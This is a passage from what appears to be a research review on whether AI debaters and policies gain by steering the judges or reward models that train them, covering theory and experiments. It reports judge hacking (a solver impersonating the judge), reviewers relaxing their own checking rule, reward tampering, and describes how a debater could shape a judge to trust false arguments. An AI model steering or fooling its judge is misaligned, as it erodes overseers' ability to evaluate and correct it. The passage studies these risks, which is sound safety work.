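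Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a fixed function that the participants can only query. They prove that no protocol limited to such queries can need substantially fewer. This strong efficiency result doesn't apply to a judge whose answers change with training.

### When debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

Much of the theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a Proposer answers a new question each round and a Responder argues against the answer. Both debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They see each verdict but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer answers wrongly.

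One of their examples repeats a single yes-or-no question, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. One is decisive and produces the correct verdict whatever the Responder says. With the other, the verdict follows the Responder. The Proposer doesn't know which answer is right or which argument is decisive, so it tries combinations of answer and argument, keeping each one until it loses.

Suppose the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time. If the Responder objects, the Proposer loses and tries something else, but if the Responder agrees, the Proposer wins and repeats the wrong answer forever. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer loses only 1.5 times on average before finding the right combination.

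A Responder that aims only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because a Proposer with the decisive argument always wins. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring a Responder by the debates it lost but could have won, which makes objecting the best policy. The failure is less worrying for ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually rewards average performance, because objecting also wins more debates on average. But the example shows that one debater can determine what the other learns, even when the judge never changes.

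Lechner and colleagues also give a case where opposed debaters get half their answers wrong while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This result also depends on a worst-case standard. The case includes one question whose verdict doesn't depend on the arguments, and many others on which the Proposer can be beaten half the time. A Proposer that guesses forever on that one question still meets the standard, because guessing there doesn't make its worst case any worse. A learner that responded to its losses would get the question right after one mistake.

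The results on faulty verdicts are more troubling for real protocols. In one example, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If an average of *k* verdicts are wrong, the debaters can make at least 1.5*k* mistakes, which over 3*k* rounds is no better than guessing.

More generally, if the best deterministic debaters would make d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. So a few random errors by the judge may not always average out. A debater that could induce a few wrong verdicts might also cause more mistakes than the number of verdicts it changed.

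### Who could steer whom

The possible shapers depend on who learns from whom:

| Learner | What it learns from | Possible shaper | Premise at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | The estimator's probabilities and the judge's verdicts | Estimator | The prover chooses its best policy against an estimator that replies optimally |
| Estimator | The prover's arguments and the judge's verdicts | Prover | The estimator stays close to its best reply |
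| Judge, if retrained | Debate transcripts, with human labels or other feedback | Either debater | The reward function stays the same |
| Co-player, such as another copy of the agent | Shared tasks and feedback | The other copy | Using the copies together adds no risk |

**Debater.** A prover could gain by varying its arguments faster than the estimator adapts. For example, it could hide flaws in one kind of subclaim until the estimator rates that kind as more likely to be flawed, then switch to another. Updating the estimator more often reduces this advantage. If the estimator is also a no-regret learner, the constant-sum result from the last section limits the prover's long-run gain.

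An estimator can't steer a prover by accepting a loss to punish it, as the LOLA responder did when it refused offers in the ultimatum game. The estimator and prover play a zero-sum game, so the estimator's best reply is already the one that hurts the prover most. The estimator could still exploit a prover that learns slowly, for instance by letting some false claims succeed until the prover relies on them.

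The constant-sum result doesn't protect the judge, because the debaters' payoffs are opposed only to each other and don't depend directly on the judge's accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each win half their debates, and the judge is right in 90% of them. The judge then learns to favour confident arguments, which Alice is better at making. She now wins 60% of debates, and the judge is right in only 70%. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, Alice averages 0.2 and Bob −0.2, so their payoffs still add up to zero even though the judge is right less often.

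Bob has a reason to resist, since he loses whatever Alice gains. But a naive Bob doesn't consider what the judge will learn from the debate, and a Bob who does may steer that learning towards his own strengths instead of the truth. If J is the judge's parameters, the equilibrium argument concerns V(θ₁, θ₂, J). A debater that shapes the judge improves V(θ₁, θ₂, J + ΔJ(θ₁, θ₂)), where ΔJ is the judge's next update, which depends on both debaters' behaviour.

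Related protocols treat the judge as a player and have it lead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a verifier scores solutions from a helpful prover and a sneaky one. The desired guarantees hold exactly when the verifier and provers are at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves a similar correspondence for systems with several provers. Training may reverse this order. If a developer quickly refits the judge to the output of a slowly changing policy, the policy in effect leads.

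A judge could also be the shaper, giving verdicts now that change how the debaters argue later. A judge trained only for accuracy on each verdict has no direct incentive to do this, but a judge with other aims might have one. The safety case's limit on systematic error would then have to hold even if the judge were deliberately biased.

In the safety case, a single agent learns to play both debaters, so its co-player is itself. Because the two roles share weights, changing one can change the other. Ordinary training can still update each role on its own reward. But an agent that added up its rewards from both roles would always get zero, and the debate reward would give it no reason to expose its own lies.

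The sketch also includes a second copy that advises the developers while the first does research in isolation. The copies' interests need not be opposed, so they might gain by coordinating. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that using them together adds no risk. If both copies keep learning, that argument has to cover how each one's behaviour affects what the other learns, including any influence that passes through the developers.

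## When would an agent in training gain by steering its judge?

Whether a debater gains by influencing what its judge learns depends on which of the debater's later rewards its training counts.

Suppose a model argues before a judge in two rounds, and the judge updates in between. If the model argues plainly, it earns 1 in each round. It can also steer, using arguments that the current judge scores lower but that teach the judge a standard the model can meet more easily. It then earns 0.6 in the first round and 1.5 in the second. Let γ be the weight on the second round:

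| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Return over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue plainly | 1 | 1 | 1 + γ |
| Steer | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 + 1.5γ |

If training treats each round as a separate episode, the model learns to argue plainly, because that earns 1 and steering earns 0.6. If training adds up both rounds, steering earns more when 0.5γ is greater than 0.4, which means γ must be above 0.8. The model's ability to move the judge is the same in both cases.

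The threshold falls if the judge keeps its new standard. If the model loses 0.4 once and gains 0.5 in every later round, steering is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.44. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for agents that can change the preferences of the people who score them. Their theorem covers cases with two possible standards and a one-way switch between them, where the current standard determines the reward at each step. If the best long-run average after the switch is higher than the best without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will make the switch. Carroll and colleagues also warn that retraining on fresh feedback may not undo the change, because a person whose preferences have shifted may confirm the new ones.

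An agent trained with a short horizon can still have reasons to influence its judge. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but lowers their trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Similarly, if steering earned 1.1 in the first round instead of 0.6, single-episode training would teach the agent to steer, and the change in the judge would be a side effect.

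When steering lowers the agent's immediate reward, the agent needs a reason to give weight to what happens after the judge's update. The developer may have defined the return to include later rewards, a selection process outside the training loop may have the same effect, or the model's own goals may extend beyond the update.

### When the return spans judge updates by design

Meta-learned shapers get this horizon from training on the total reward over a trial, which spans many of the opponent's updates. A developer could create a similar horizon just by giving an agent long tasks. Suppose an agent works on a research project for a month while the developer retrains the judge every week on the work so far. If the judge scores the whole project at the end, the agent's early work influences how all of it is scored.

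The relevant episode is therefore the set of actions that share a reward, which is how Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the term. An episode may extend over several transcripts. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and every earlier action gets full credit for it. In the two-round example, this is equivalent to γ = 1, well above the threshold.

Even in a short episode, an agent can gain by steering its judge if the developer updates the judge on a batch of debates and then uses the updated judge to score the same batch. With this regrading, a debate can raise its own score by changing the judge.

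A developer might also deliberately reward a model for anticipating the judge's learning. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study training in which a reward model, a judge that gives numerical scores, learns repeatedly from feedback on the policy's latest answers. They show that the full gradient of the policy's reward has two parts, the ordinary policy gradient and a term they call parameter steering, which comes from the effect of the policy's answers on the reward model's next parameters. Standard training drops the steering term, as naive learning does.

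They propose putting it back, because in their model it makes the policy behave better. A simplified version replaces the judge's score r for an answer with

r − k(r − U)

where U is the answer's true value and k depends on the chosen strength of the correction and on how far training on the answer moves its own score. Suppose k is 1. The judge gives answer A a score of 8, though its true value is 5, and gives answer B a score of 4, though its true value is 6. An ordinary policy learns to give A. The corrected scores are 5 for A and 6 for B, so a policy that anticipates the next update learns to give B.

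This works because the next update pulls each score towards the truth. But if A persuades human labellers to value it at 10, the judge learns from that value and A's corrected score is also 10. Anticipating the update then makes A even more attractive. Whether foresight helps or harms therefore depends on whether the policy can influence the feedback the judge learns from.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using another frozen model in place of human labellers. On 817 test questions, a separate model picked the corrected policy's answer 440 times and the ordinary policy's 256 times, with the rest tied. But this version of the correction used the stand-in labeller whenever it chose an answer to train on, so better information may explain much of the gain. A version that estimated the correction from recent changes in the judge's scores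 had only 242 wins, with 201 losses and 374 ties.

### When selection rewards steering by accident

A training method can hide an incentive from a learner, and a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would come to pursue it, given enough capacity and experience. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's later inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its users or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

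In the first of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

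| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains an agent half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step, so an agent averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The agents were meant to care only about the current step, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Cooperating is like steering a judge because the agent gives up reward now to improve the conditions it will face next.

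Ordinary learners nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed, even though each learner's own update was still based only on the current step. Selection compared learners after their earlier behaviour had affected their scores, and it copied the ones that had invested.

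A longer horizon was only part of the explanation, because some populations failed even when selection happened after every step. The researchers traced the rest to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to occur when conditions are good. They confirmed that this correlation can be enough by testing Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without any outer selection. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but this required a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without them, the agent always learned to defect.

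The same thing could happen when a developer chooses between finished models. Suppose 20 debaters train with separate judges and the developer keeps the debater with the highest score in the last round. In the two-round example, a debater that steered scores 1.5 in that round and one that argued plainly scores 1. The 0.4 that the first debater lost earlier by steering doesn't count, so this selection favours steering more strongly than adding up the two rounds would. However, the developer can only choose among behaviours that training has already produced, and comparing three or four models applies much less selection pressure than an algorithm that replaces hundreds of learners after every few steps.

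Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of an investment. This reduced failures in both tests nearly to the level of ordinary learners, except that small populations with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the debating example, sharing one judge among all 20 debaters would have a similar effect, because the plain debaters would benefit from the steered judge too.

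Swapping did little to help in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article raised users' interest in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training there, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Swapping may not have reduced these changes much because the copies of the environment had diverged and needed different recommendations. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

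### When the model itself looks further ahead

A model can also care about what happens after an episode ends, even if no reward in training depended on it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within those ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals might score equally well in training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post on LessWrong, uses the term "instrumental reward-seeking" for a model that reasons about pleasing its overseers now to achieve something else later.

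A model with such a goal might accept 0.6 instead of 1 if it expected the judge's next update to serve that goal. Redwood Research reports signs of reward-seeking in some current models, but a model that wants only the current episode's reward would argue plainly here.

Ordinary training also works against steering of this kind. Each time the model steers, it earns 0.4 less reward than it could have, so the next update makes steering less likely. Steering disappears more slowly when training has more of what Carlsmith calls slack, the extent to which it tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Steering that barely lowers the reward could last much longer.

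### Choosing one's own standard

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal account of when an agent can influence the standard it will be judged by. The agent in the paper learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. A learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on everything that has happened. Averaging the reward functions, using these probabilities as weights, gives an expected reward function.

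The process is riggable if the agent can change this expectation, as predicted in advance, by choosing a different policy. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier, so the child can earn 10 by the banker's standard but only 1 by the doctor's. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals what both already think. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

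Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point by either standard:

| | Banker's standard | Doctor's standard | Standard the child adopts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother on both standards. The child still asks the mother, because it ends up with a score of 9 if it asks her and 1 if it asks him. It accepts a guaranteed loss of one point on either standard so that it can choose the standard that gives it the higher score.

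Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never does this when the process is unriggable. But every riggable process can produce such a loss after some relabelling of its reward functions. Relabelling changes the reward function that each history leads to but keeps the process otherwise the same.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the expected reward function doesn't change. But after a swap the agent gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

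Agents can also rig a process by avoiding feedback. In a grid-world version of the career example, both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its reward function weighted the two careers equally. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which the agent knew it would have adopted if it had asked, the same behavior scored −0.1.

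A judge that learns only from a fixed set of correctly labelled debates is uninfluenceable, at least by the debaters now in training. If it learns from the debaters' transcripts, and their choice of arguments changes what it learns on average, the learning process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues think that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. They also say that any process can be made uninfluenceable by using the reward function it would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed default policy.

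These results concern an agent that plans with full knowledge of the learning process and scores all its past actions by the standard it ends up with. A debater rewarded each round by the current judge has less to gain from steering the judge, since a later standard can't raise its earlier scores.

### Influence over feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. Such influence can help an agent get reward only if a causal path runs from its action, through the reward function, to a reward it is trying to maximise. For a debater, the path would run from an argument to the judge's update and then to a later score. If that score isn't part of the debater's objective, there is no such path. Checking for a path can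 rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an agent may be able to influence its reward function without gaining from it.

In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The developer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself. Three kinds of agent behave differently:

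| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward from whatever reward function is in force at each step | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| Reward by its current function, knowing that later updates will change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current function, planning as if its behaviour would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |

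The agent in the second row steers by keeping its reward function from learning. Such a debater would not want to teach the judge an easier standard, but it might try to prevent the judge from discovering a mistake, so that its later versions would continue to satisfy its current standard.

### Does one episode get credit for moving the judge?

In ordinary training, a single debate hardly affects the judge, and the model gets no credit for that effect. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 debates between judge updates, and steering in all of them would produce the full gain of 0.5 per debate in the next round. Steering in only one lowers its score in that debate by 0.4 and raises its score in each later debate very slightly. As in the parallel games that Meulemans and colleagues analysed, these small gains still add up, here to 0.5, but ordinary training updates the model on each debate using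 only that debate's score.

Rare judge updates make steering still less attractive. If the judge changes only once every 100 policy updates, even a learner that takes later debates into account has to wait for the benefit. It would gain from steering only if it gave each policy update at least 0.998 times the weight of the one before.

The usual reply is that all 1,000 debates come from copies of the same policy, so if the policy learns to steer, all the copies steer. Each debate in the current round then loses 0.4 and each debate in the next round gains 0.5, however many debates there are. The policy as a whole therefore faces the original two-round choice.

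The reply shows that the incentive is present, but training may still hide it. Suppose steering always costs 0.4 and a judge that was steered in the last round always adds 0.5:

| | Judge not steered last round | Judge steered last round |
|---|---|---|
| Argue plainly | 1 | 1.5 |
| Steer | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A policy that always steers averages 1.1, and one that always argues plainly averages 1. But training compares debates scored by the same judge, and in both columns plain debates score higher than steered ones. Steering the judge raises the scores of plain and steered debates alike, so the increase doesn't reinforce steering. The prisoner's dilemma test has the same structure, and ordinary policy-gradient learners defected in it.

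Some theory also supports the objection. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Bell and others about environments whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. In these environments, learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best once the agent takes the effects of having that policy as given. Always steering isn't ratifiable in this example, since a debater facing a steered judge does better by arguing plainly. But an agent could still steer for long periods without converging to that policy. The Q-learning agents that failed the prisoner's dilemma test were still mostly cooperating after 50,000 steps.

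The objection is therefore convincing for a policy that learns from separate episodes by ordinary policy gradients. It is much weaker when a developer chooses between whole policies that were each trained with their own judge, because the comparison includes the effect that all of a policy's copies had on its judge. It doesn't apply to a model that predicts that its copies will argue as it does and has goals that depend on the results.

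A policy can change its judge even without any incentive to steer it. Gauthier and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a policy that ignores its influence on the judge exploits the judge's errors, and training the judge on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent what people valued. The policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it, although its training gave it no credit for changing the judge.

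## What do experiments on training against judges show?

In most debate experiments so far, developers keep the judge's weights fixed, so the debaters can't shape it. These experiments show how strongly training pushes a model to exploit its judge. Testing whether a model would steer its judge requires a judge that developers retrain between rounds or that learns throughout training.

### Judges that stay fixed

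*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge, so for most of training a weaker model grades a stronger one.

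For each debate, the researchers sample eight verdicts. If six favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with a baseline in which Alice trains alone on the judge's verdicts, and with a ceiling in which a program rewards her for matching the true answer:

| Training | Alice's peak accuracy | Judge's reliability during training |
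|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Alice alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Reliability here means the correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether Alice was right. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. She did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A change in inputs alone can therefore change a judge's behaviour a great deal.

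With Bob present, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

Slower learning may explain part of this stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so she would have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But debate itself also seems to help. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob's critique kept the judge more reliable than in the baseline, and a rebuttal from Alice improved reliability further. Slower learning is less likely to explain that further improvement, because both conditions were forms of debate.

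Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They set a limit of 50 to 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, which kept Bob from exploiting the judge's preference for long text. However, Bob may need more space to explain a subtle error.

Other measures failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. In preliminary debate experiments, training Alice with a critic that didn't train alongside her worked no better than training her without a critic. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he still learned to nitpick because he was rewarded for winning. In a concurrent study by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver's accuracy also rose, but judge hacking got worse over training.

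Alice and Bob learn from each other, so one could in principle shape the other. The researchers played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Later versions of Alice did better against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a given Alice until about 25%. After those points neither clearly improved, and there was no obvious cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but the comparison doesn't test for shaping, because each role trained only on the reward from the current debate.

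An earlier experiment found that debate training can help a fixed judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and then used it to judge debates about short stories that it couldn't read. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to win these debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no upward trend in accuracy.

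### Judges that developers retrain

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers repeatedly collect preferences between a model's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the model to score well. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over the rounds, the model became less able to earn undeservedly high scores, though some of this overoptimisation remained after the fourth round. For most methods, true quality improved more slowly after the third round.

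The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from every round so far. Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was also robust. Policies that built on earlier rounds' training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A policy's behaviour in one round can therefore harm later rounds even though it isn't rewarded for doing so.

The policy in these experiments had limited influence over its judge. The policy's answers determined what the large model labelled, but the large model's preferences never changed.

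A judge can also become less accurate without any feedback loop. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, the judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers, depending on the judge and the training method. Retraining on those answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on both sets in turn performed more evenly across them than judges trained on either alone.

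None of the models that wrote the answers had trained against these judges, so none were steering them. A debater that improves during training changes its judge's inputs in a similar way, so a fall in the judge's accuracy alone is not evidence of shaping.

### Judges that learn throughout training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model at every step of the policy's training. The policy answers a mathematics question several times, and a rule-based checker selects an answer that matches the reference. Another model rewrites this answer to make it wrong, and the reward model learns to score the correct answer above the wrong one.

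A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 38.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training against a frozen reward model lowered the average to 24.8%, while training against the updated one raised it to 42.7%. Using the checker as the reward gave 42.2%, so the updates mainly prevented the decline that occurred with the frozen reward model.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout. The policy wrote the examples the reward model learned from, but had little influence over which ones counted as correct. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct. However, the reward model could have become less accurate on the policy's own answers without its benchmark accuracy changing.

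Training was less stable when one set of weights learned both to write and to evaluate. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, with rewards from unit tests. In a second version, the same added weights also learned to repair failed programs and, to a small extent, to choose the better of two programs. After five rounds, the second version had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the first version had, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text.

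The second version kept improving on its training problems, but on a separate benchmark of 164 problems it scored 77.1%, compared with 79.6% for both the original model and the version that only wrote programs. That gap is about four problems in a single run, so the loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence than the increase in drift. Because the reward always came from unit tests, the model had nothing to gain by changing how it evaluated programs, so steering can't explain the drift.

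Training collapses most clearly when a model supplies its own reward. One such method treats the model's most common answer as correct, so training can reinforce a common mistake. *Co-RL* (2026) instead has a Qwen model and a Llama model supervise each other. Training stayed stable, and both models scored about 22 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than models trained on their own most common answers. Each model affected what the other learned, but the method didn't reward either of them for doing so.

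In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the training order that the theory of prover-estimator debate recommends, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. Both began as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model. Other language models supplied the true answers to the final subclaims. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without improving. These measurements don't support the abstract's claim that agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

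Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The experiment shows that small models struggle to learn this game, so it can't test whether a prover that had learned to play would steer the estimator.

### When feedback teaches a reviewer to stop checking

The most useful control comes from reviewers that learn through memory instead of weight updates. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that complete tasks and review each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allow a reviewer to accept work only after reading its complete log. In the main test, messages are too short to carry the log, so the agents should always reject. But the work is correct 87% of the time, and a reviewer who rejects correct work then gets feedback from the environment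 that the verdict was wrong.

A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting unseen work earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. Agents built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model always rejected such work in the first episode. Many then wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule. Over the ten episodes, the agents accepted work without the log in 72.5% of their verdicts.

Most of this drift came from the environment's feedback rather than from how an agent's partner reviewed, though it looks like two agents teaching each other to be lenient. Luo and colleagues tested this by pairing an ordinary agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, but the ordinary agent still did so in 69.0% of its own. The 95% interval for the change in the ordinary agent's rate runs from a fall of 13.5 points to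 a rise of 5.5.

The trained partner wasn't trying to influence anyone, so the test doesn't show that a deliberate shaper would fail. Such a shaper might exploit the same feedback by doing reliable work until the reviewer stopped checking.

### Do changed beliefs carry over?

A debater can shape a judge only if the effects of one debate last into later ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested a simple form of this carry-over. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with humans and weaker language models as judges. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

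For example, a judge might believe that supersonic airliners never existed. The judge reads a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answers whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Choosing the commercial flight suggests that the debate changed the judge's general belief.

| Judge and question asked afterwards | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
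|---|---|---|
| Humans, same claim | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans, related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same claim | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, related claim | 51.8% | 51.0% |

Only the first change is statistically significant. The human percentages for related claims correspond to 45 and 52 correct answers out of 89, and the 95% interval for the later figure, 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, because people did about equally well afterwards on the same claim and on a related one, but the interval for that difference, −15 to +13 points, is compatible with full transfer or none.

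The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is also weak evidence against carry-over. Debate didn't improve the model's accuracy on the original claim, so there was no gain to transfer. Its system prompt also kept repeating the belief it had been given at the start.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for this purpose. A shaper could benefit from false beliefs that carried over, but average accuracy would hide them if some judges moved towards the truth and others away from it. A better measure would be how often a judge's later answers agreed with the side that had persuaded it. Even that would cover only the next question, but a shaper needs an effect that lasts through further debates or a weight update.

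### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a shaper against a learning judge. In the closest one, by Garcia Segura and colleagues, one language model shaped another in two-by-two games. The studies of learning judges used policies that trained on the judges' current scores. These studies document drift and stability, but apart from the paired test by Luo and colleagues, they include little that could distinguish steering from ordinary instability.

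A small experiment could fill the gap. Researchers randomly assign a debater a correct or incorrect answer to defend, with equal probability, so it can't raise its score by getting better at the problems. The judge is a small language model. After every round of 100 debates, the researchers use the correct answers to update the judge's weights. Each trial lasts five rounds, after which they reset the judge to its starting weights.

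The shaper trains on its total score over the trial. The control debater trains on each round's score separately, with an identical judge and the same number of debates. The researchers then repeat both conditions with a frozen judge:

| Debater trains on | Judge learns between rounds | Judge stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Each round's score | Persuasion and ordinary co-adaptation | Persuasion |
| The whole trial's score | The same, plus any steering | Persuasion, with a longer horizon |

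The experiment needs the frozen judge because training on whole trials also changes how often the debater updates and how noisy its reward is. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for chemistry models, keeps its judge frozen for a similar reason, to separate the policy's progress from the effects of co-training. If the shaper is steering the judge, the longer horizon should give it an advantage only when the judge learns. The shaper should also score lower than the control debater in early rounds and higher in later ones.

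Even with correct labels, the debater could influence what the judge learns. It might give up some early wins by citing sources only when its answer is right, until the judge learns to trust cited sources. It could then cite sources for wrong answers too.

To measure the damage, both final judges should grade the same new debates. One suitable measure is the agent score difference from Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. It compares how strongly a judge believes a debater who argues for the true answer with how strongly it believes one who argues for the false answer:

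log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

The two probabilities come from separate debates, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. If steering raises the second probability to 0.75, that difference falls to 0.06, and honesty loses most of its advantage.

A thousand trials would take 5,000 small updates of the judge. A version that takes less compute could use a judge that keeps notes, like the reviewers that Luo and colleagues studied, but it would provide weaker evidence about judges whose weights change. A positive result would be strong evidence, because the debater would have steered a judge that always learned the right answers. A negative result would provide weaker evidence about judges that learn from human feedback, since a debater might also be able to influence the feedback.

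## Can a training protocol be made hard to steer?

### Freezing the judge

Freezing the judge eliminates shaping, as long as the judge also keeps no notes between cases. But any flaw the judge starts with will remain, and the policy can find it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, against three judges from the same family:

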